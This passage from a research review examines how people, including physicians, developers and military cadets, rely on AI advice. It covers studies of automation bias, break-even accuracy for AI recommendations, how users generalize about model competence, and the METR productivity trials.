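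Kücking and colleagues (2026) found no clear overall effect of introducing the AI. An earlier paper from the group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), describes the same task with 210 participants and reports that half the recommendations were wrong. If the 2026 analysis used the same split, an average effect near zero means that the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice were about equal, so the break-even accuracy is near 50%.

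*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured both the gain from correct AI advice and the loss from wrong advice. Participants, including students, interpreted X-ray images, then saw an AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it, and could change their answers. Overall, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

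The other study, by Orson Xu and colleagues, was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, where Xu works.

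| Study and group | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
| X-rays, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Skin conditions, laypeople | 13 | 21 | 62% |

The gains are almost identical, so the differences in break-even accuracy come from the losses. An AI that was right 55% of the time would have helped the X-ray students and harmed the laypeople. As a check on this arithmetic, the students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points over all the images, which the formula gives if the AI was right on about 62% of them, well above the students' break-even accuracy of 42%.

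These low thresholds do not justify using a poor AI. The X-ray participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so some of their gain may have come from taking a second look, in which case the true threshold is higher. The figures for laypeople could be percentage points or relative changes, but the break-even accuracy is the same either way if the gain and the loss start from the same level. All three thresholds count a missed melanoma or fracture the same as a false alarm.

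### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinic records

The errors in these experiments were more frequent than in ordinary use, so it is also useful to study a model's own mistakes in real care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined records from July to September 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers there could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o, and they did so in 47% of consultations. In 1,469 of these records, a panel of physicians compared the officer's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

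Reviewers judged that 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The final notes reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. Separately, the model made up or misread information in 50 responses. For example, it read "FGC" in one set of notes as female genital circumcision, when the officer had meant "fair general condition". Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the adopted advice.

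The model also prevented some mistakes. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the officers' first notes and judged that the model's advice had reduced the risk in 118 records, about a fifth of that number. Officers adopted harmful advice in fewer records than this. But they were more likely to adopt harmful advice when the model gave it than to correct their own errors when they had the chance, and Agweyu and colleagues see this as a reason to improve the software and add local safeguards.

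The 58% is an observed figure and doesn't estimate the loss, because nobody randomly assigned the advice and the records cannot show what the officers would have written without it. The mistakes in the harmful advice were broadly similar to those in the officers' first notes, so some officers may already have been planning the treatment that the model recommended. Others may have changed a sound plan to follow it. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a randomized trial, which is why they plant errors even though this makes the study less realistic.

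Older software has had similar effects in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models and infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

### What reduced the loss

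#### Knowledge of the subject

Experts with more experience in the task itself were consistently less affected by wrong advice. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists did 37 points worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, while inexperienced radiologists did 60 points worse. In the skin study, primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students were noticeably more likely to defer to it. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

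The 2024 wound paper suggests that training in a narrow skill helps people resist wrong advice. Participants with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46%, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. People who had done well on the images without AI also agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, and physicians agreed with slightly fewer than nurses. Age made no difference. But the researchers did not randomly assign the training, and people who chose to get certified may have been more careful to begin with. Together, the measured factors explained only about a quarter of the variation between participants. The 2026 analysis also found that experience and qualifications help, but it comes from the same research group and probably used many of the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation.

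In the 2024 paper, participants who rated the system as more beneficial also accepted more of its errors. They gave these ratings only after the task, so they may have rated the system highly because they had agreed with it. The 2026 paper found no significant effect of trust in AI on accuracy.

Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists, who could gain most from such a system, were also the most likely to accept its errors. The weaker Kenyan business owners may have had the same problem.

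#### Training in AI

The evidence on courses about AI is much more limited. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Sánchez notes, though, that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the errors would have lowered untrained physicians' scores more. A trial that randomly assigned both the course and the errors would show this.

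#### Judging before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgment. Those who saw it first were more likely to defer to it. This was true even of physicians, for whom the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation. The university's account does not report the size of the effect. The finding is evidence that committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice, and some teachers have already adopted the practice. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a framework for supervising trainee doctors in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's.

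A person who defers less to wrong advice may also defer less to right advice. That may be why, in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the model was usually right, physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw its analysis first.

#### Explanations

An explanation might help an expert find the flaw in a wrong answer, or it might make the answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. The errors were GPT-4's own mistakes, and none were planted. One group got only a diagnosis, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and a third GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without GPT-4.

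Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group, while the other two formats, a bare answer and a ranked list, had no clear effect. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only weakly support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with the bare answer. With the ranked list, they matched GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. The reasoning therefore seems to have been safer than a list but no safer than a bare answer.

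Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right on 80% of the cases in that format, 75% as a bare answer and 65% as the first item on the list. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The percentages for wrong diagnoses rest on only four to seven cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone.

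#### Warnings

In a second trial by the Pakistani team, posted in June 2026, some physicians got a warning along with the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 physicians with AI training. As in the 2025 trial, they worked on six cases and could consult a model, this time ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and for each case an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average of judgments by three language models, each from a different developer.

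Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14 points by which planted errors lowered scores in the 2025 trial. But the two trials used different models and participants, and the 2026 trial had no group with error-free advice, so we don't know how much the errors lowered scores in that trial. The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Some of the gain may also have come from the three cases without errors, if a green light persuaded physicians to accept good advice.

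The lights may work less well on a model's own mistakes. ChatGPT would probably not have made the errors that researchers insert into its answers, and other good models are likely to spot them. But ChatGPT's own errors may come from gaps in knowledge or misleading details that affect the other models too. In those cases, the light would be green even though the physician needed a warning.

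## Whether users can tell where a model will fail

Physicians wouldn't need warning lights if they could tell which of a model's answers to doubt. The consultant experiment didn't test this ability in professionals, but other researchers have asked people to predict which questions a model will answer correctly, check its answers, and estimate how much it helped them. Most participants did badly, though expertise seems to help with checking.

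### Generalizing from one answer to the next

People can usually judge one another's competence from a few examples. Someone who can explain a difficult point of tax law can almost certainly add a column of figures, because people learn arithmetic long before tax law. Language models don't acquire skills in that order, so the same inference can fail when applied to them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of inference and named it the "human generalization function". The function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), gives a person's belief that a model *f* will answer a new question *x* correctly after they have seen it answer another question *x*′.

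These beliefs matter because people rely on them to decide what to use a model for. Suppose two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question. But a user who sees that Model A can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic and get no errors, while a user who assumes Model B can do all mathematics will also give it single-variable calculus and get wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, some pattern of use makes the better model perform worse, unless one of the models is always right or always wrong. They do not show that people actually use models this way.

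To find out how people generalize, the researchers recruited participants on Prolific. Each one estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate if they wished. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's estimates for the second question. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones, with a 46% chance of a revised estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, according to a statistical model fitted to the data.

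People's revised predictions were sometimes wrong because the model failed in ways we wouldn't expect of a person. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, solved a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions, then failed one with almost the same wording. It correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but answered incorrectly when asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a son's games was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that Llama-2 would get the second question right.

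*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes two relevant studies. Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's performance well but language models' performance poorly. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge how hard a task is for a language model by how hard it is for a human, even though the two don't match.

#### Why the most capable model did worst at high stakes

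Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs would match the real performance of eight language models. They scored each belief with the formula

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The first half of the formula rewards people for trusting right answers, and the other half rewards them for distrusting wrong ones. The number α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with these priorities should use the model only if their belief is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The reasoning is the same as for a physician who treats a patient only above a certain probability of disease.

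| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%. People see a capable model answer more questions correctly, so they expect more correct answers from it. These expectations help at low stakes, because GPT-4 is usually right. At the 99% threshold, its wrong answers carry nearly all the weight in the score, and people impressed by GPT-4 are slightly less likely to doubt them.

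The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, differ by only 0.013. The score at that threshold is close to how much people would distrust a model's wrong answers, on average. So they would give a wrong answer from GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for one from Alpaca.

The score also leaves out how often each model is wrong, because Vafa and colleagues divide it by the best score that a perfect judge of the same model could get. If GPT-4 makes half as many errors as Alpaca and people miss nearly the same share of them, GPT-4's users will still act on fewer wrong answers. The result therefore concerns how easily people would be fooled by each error, and doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm overall.

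The beliefs in the table are estimates, too. The survey never named a model, and each estimate depends only on the two questions and whether the model got the first one right. The study did not give participants extended practice with GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people may generalize differently from one another, and that their expectations may change as they become more familiar with language models.

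### Learning from a model's mistakes

Users who start with wrong expectations could still correct them through experience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people, who made 30 decisions each. They worked with a single AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and chose whether to accept each of its answers or do the work themselves. The researchers scripted the answers so that the AI had a fixed accuracy on each task.

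Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next, even though an AI's skill at grammar is a poor guide to its skill at planning a trip. If one participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than another's at the end of one task, it was still 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose a user thinks a tool is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 out of 10 cases right. If it then gets only 5 of the next 10 right, she should count 13 successes in 20 and lower her estimate to 65%. If she adjusted half as much, she would lower it only to 72.5%. "Half" is a rough figure because it depends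 on how firmly participants are assumed to have held their first estimates.

Participants decided whether to accept an answer mainly by how accurate they believed the AI to be, so misjudging its accuracy led them to rely on it too much or too little.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on which tasks it fails at. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a payment of 50 cents for each success.

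The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because a person who can't draw a simple diagram is unlikely to manage a hard one. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, participants who saw failures on simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI more, but this barely affected what they were willing to pay.

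If the ten attempts were a fair guide to the tool, a chance at 50 cents was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants greatly undervalued the reliable version of the tool and slightly undervalued the unreliable one. Some of this may be caution about losing money, or doubt about their own skill, since they had to write the requests for the new diagrams themselves. But the pattern is consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues observed.

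Anthis and colleagues propose that people can use a tool well even if it doesn't resemble a person. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and can't do anything else, yet everyone knows when to use one. On this view, a model's uneven abilities are a problem only if users can't learn where it fails. The errors in the diagram experiment followed a very simple pattern that participants could spot within ten examples. GPT-4's mistake in the brand case would have been much harder to predict, and the diagram experiment can't show how people cope with errors of that kind.

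### Judging one's own gain

Professionals might not need to predict failures if they noticed afterwards that a tool had slowed them down. The best evidence on this comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each.

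The developers forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could still work without AI if they didn't expect it to help.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
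|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The slowdown was plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%, and the developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time lies well outside that range. By the end of the study they had worked both with and without AI and had recorded their own hours, yet their estimate had moved only 4 percentage points from their original forecast. They never did the same task twice, so they could not directly compare the two ways of working.

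The developers could leave the tool unused, so the slowdown is also evidence that they could not tell which tasks AI would speed up. If they had known, they could have used it only on those tasks and lost almost no time on the others. But some may have used it for other reasons, such as finding the work more pleasant with it or thinking the researchers wanted them to.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that 5 contributed, evidence against 6, and mixed or no evidence for the other 10. Many of the likely causes are specific to these projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The researchers warn against concluding that AI tools are useless elsewhere or that later tools wouldn't help these same developers.

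#### The later trial and survey

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The 10 who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect.

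METR regards these figures as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which made it easier to refuse. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are too low because they leave out the tasks on which AI helps most.

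That argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, which the first trial put in doubt. A blog post by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support for this assumption. TFD reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially shorter with AI. Developers may therefore have some idea where AI helps, but the 6-point difference could be chance in data this noisy, and the post relies on the same incomplete set of tasks.

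People's own reports are much more favorable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said that AI tools made them 3 times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, even though the project hardly needs one.

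Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which fell during the first trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But there are other signs that respondents overestimated their gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR leans toward the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

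### Checking the answer

Someone who can't predict where a model will fail could still check each answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well people do this when they know a model is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In one study, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 got 75% of these questions right. Participants gave their view, discussed the question with GPT-4 and then gave their view again. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

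In the other study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research its claims online. One group also got structured guidance, written by GPT-4, on how to check the claims. Like the prompting overview in the consultant experiment, the guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer may also contain many accurate details, and a reader who confirms several could easily conclude that the rest is sound. The study tested guidance under unfavorable conditions, because participants weren't experts in the subjects and the advice came from the model whose mistakes they were trying to find. A checklist written by a specialist might work better.

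The researchers also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who talked to a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Even so, the pattern suggests that people did well by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else without questioning it. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

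#### Professionals with a flawed data task

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues tested professionals on a more realistic problem. The 20 participants worked at a large technology company as data scientists, designers, product managers or software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring test that gives applicants several days.

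The data did not show which employees had left, a gap mentioned in the written instructions, so there was nothing to train a program to predict. The agent usually invented the missing information from the other data. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then train a program to identify leavers from their hours and meetings. Such a program can be over 90% accurate because it only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, but it reveals nothing about who will really leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained program, 11 had this circular error in their work.

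None of the 12 participants with little data-science experience recognized a circular error in their own program. Two of the 8 experts did, though not every participant's program contained one. The experts averaged 51% on questions about their own work and the novices 22%, but three experts scored zero. One of those three had given the job to three automated assistants and ran out of time before checking the result. Eight of the 20 participants couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, although this was in the instructions.

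Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were much more confident in their results, but their work was no more valid. The effects of trust and skill are hard to separate in this study because the experts tended to trust AI more, and only one of the eight was skeptical of it.

Participants who understood their program best had completed 30% of the required work on average, while those who understood it least had completed 76%. A manager who saw only the finished documents would probably have preferred those from the people who understood them least. With several days instead of 30 minutes, the experts might have caught the error and finished the job. The sample is also small and from a single company, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

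### How the frontier moved in 2025 and 2026

A user who has learned one model's weaknesses has to learn them again when a new version arrives. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) reviews evidence on where models have overtaken human experts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, the leading models had passed the experts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, after experts had translated the problems into formal notation and the computers had run for days. A year later, another DeepMind system earned 35 points working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

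Models can also complete longer tasks than before. According to METR, the length of the software and research tasks that a model can finish half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the tasks that a model finishes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long. Whether a task is inside the frontier can therefore depend on whether the user will check the result.

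The review discounts several well-known results. Microsoft researchers reported that their system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who couldn't search for information or consult a colleague, and the company was testing its own product. In an evaluation by OpenAI, professionals in 44 occupations compared work by models and by human experts without knowing which was which. They judged the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the experts' in just under half of the tasks.

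Margondai and colleagues argue that people still do better than models on long projects and unfamiliar problems, and at recognizing their own errors. Some of their evidence is old, and newer models have overtaken some of the scores. On GAIA, a test of everyday questions that require several steps, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% in 2023, but systems have improved greatly since. The claim about recognizing errors rests partly on a 2024 study in which models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. If that is still true of current models, users cannot tell where a model will fail by asking how sure it is.

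#### Executive decisions

Most of these tests have definite answers, but *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on problems closer to a consultant's work. Forty-seven professionals used cases from their own careers to write 413 questions about decisions facing European companies. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should include. Two experts independently graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. A question counted as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist.

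| Author of the answer | Questions solved | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions only) | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% |

These models are newer than the ones used in almost all the trials with professionals. They generally scored lowest on reasoning and higher on communication and knowledge of local rules, a pattern that resembles the polished but wrong notes in the brand case.

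The test probably overstates the gap between the experts and the models. Each question's author had to revise the question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This selected for questions that are hard for models, so Fable 5 would probably solve more than 57% of an executive's ordinary questions. The human answers also came from the people who had written the questions and checklists, and another expert who hadn't seen the checklist would probably have scored below 92%. In addition, the graders agreed only modestly on how to rank the answers. Still, the results give little support to the idea that models can now do judgment tasks in general.

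EuroExec tests models working alone, so it does not show whether an executive using Fable 5 would recognize the 43% of answers that fell short.

### Fewer errors, or fewer errors caught

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their users may catch a smaller share of them. The rate of undetected errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the user misses. A better model therefore raises the rate of undetected errors only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

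The invented figures below show two users whose model improves from a 20% error rate to 5%.

| User | Errors missed, old model | Errors missed, new model | Wrong answers that get through, old | Wrong answers that get through, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual checker | 50% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Careful expert | 10% | 50% | 2% | 2.5% |

The casual checker becomes much less watchful but still ends up with fewer wrong answers, because the new model makes a quarter as many errors. This holds for anyone who used to miss more than a quarter of the old model's errors, even if they stop checking completely. The expert who used to catch nine errors out of ten can end up with more wrong answers than before.

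Existing studies suggest that many professionals resemble the casual checker. In Ma and colleagues' study, eleven programs contained the circular error and only two participants recognized it. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A more accurate model should reduce the number of wrong answers that users like these accept, but the danger of a lapse in attention is greatest for the people who currently check best.

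Researchers have tested only parts of this with people. The evidence that error rates have fallen comes mainly from tests of models working alone. Anthis and colleagues showed that people will pay more for a tool they have seen fail less often. But their participants were members of the public, and the experiment measured demand for the tool, not whether people noticed its errors. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers that Margondai and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. This correlation can't show that confidence caused them to think less critically.

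Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which a language model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and judges had to decide whether to believe it. The judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so became less accurate. This shows that a stronger model can make a wrong answer more convincing, but because the researchers fixed the error rate, it doesn't show what happens when wrong answers become rare. Some experiments of this type use weaker language models as the judges, so the result is only suggestive about people.

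Loss of practice could also make experts worse at finding errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, physicians who look for growths in the colon. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the physicians found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. Critics point out that the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect this figure, and that other measures of the physicians' performance didn't clearly decline.

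None of these studies randomly assigned experts to a model that errs often or one that rarely errs, then compared how many in each group caught the same mistake. Such an experiment could give two groups of physicians 40 cases each. One group would see 12 wrong recommendations and the other only one, with the same wrong recommendation in the last case for both. To learn whether a newer model's own mistakes are also harder to spot, researchers would need to give some experts an old model and others a new one, without planting any errors.

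## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and intelligence analysts

Military personnel have taken part in far fewer experiments of this kind than physicians. Three recent studies tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, Israeli military personnel, and German soldiers doing intelligence analysis. Only the German study gave participants a language model. In the West Point study, an aid gave scripted advice about pictures of aircraft, and the Israeli study used a replica of a targeting system.

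Armed forces already use decision-support systems to identify targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that 20 people in one US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. As an example of the harm in ignoring such a system, they cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

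### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They recruited them by emailing all 529 students in a compulsory international relations course and offering a very small amount of course credit. For comparison, they used the 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25.

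Each participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. On average, they received no recommendation in one round out of nine.

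The study used no real AI. The researchers randomly attributed each recommendation to an AI or a human analyst, and randomly described that source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They also randomized whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong. The correct answer was the aircraft's actual shape, so nobody had to grade the answers. To measure over-reliance, the researchers used only the five easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide.

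| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, source "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, same base | 44.4% | 45.1% |

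Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. A separate summary in the paper gives overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. These are roughly twice the rates behind the first comparison, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the source was well tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Neither group clearly distinguished between AI and human advice. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what they were told, but the researchers assigned the descriptions independently of whether the advice was right, so the descriptions didn't indicate accuracy. An officer who responded the same way could be misled by a system whose developers had overstated how well they tested it.

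#### Wrong advice followed

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The plausible ranges, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap.

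These rates are much lower than those in the trials that gave physicians and radiologists wrong advice, but they aren't comparable because participants here could check the answer by looking at the wings and tail. They had also committed to an answer before the advice arrived, which seems to protect people from bad advice.

#### Right advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets rejected right advice as often as civilians did. But the researchers appear to have counted a rejection in every round where the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which would include rounds where the participant had already given the right answer.

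Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and about 258 of those recommendations should have been right. The researchers counted 229 rejections of right advice, which would be nearly 90% of it. But cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help. If they did as well in these rounds, their first answers differed from right advice only about 60 times. They switched about 29 times (258 minus 229), which leaves roughly 30 real rejections. The number would be higher if time pressure made cadets less accurate. Even so, the 44% doesn't measure how often people distrusted good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that someone who didn't switch may have been confident in their first answer.

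The same counts give a rough break-even accuracy. With only two possible answers, every switch to the advised answer either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share who switched to right advice is therefore the gain in the break-even formula, and the share who switched to wrong advice is the loss.

| | Loss when AI wrong | Gain when AI right | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | about 8 points | about 11 points | about 41% |
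| Public | about 18 points | about 10 points | about 65% |

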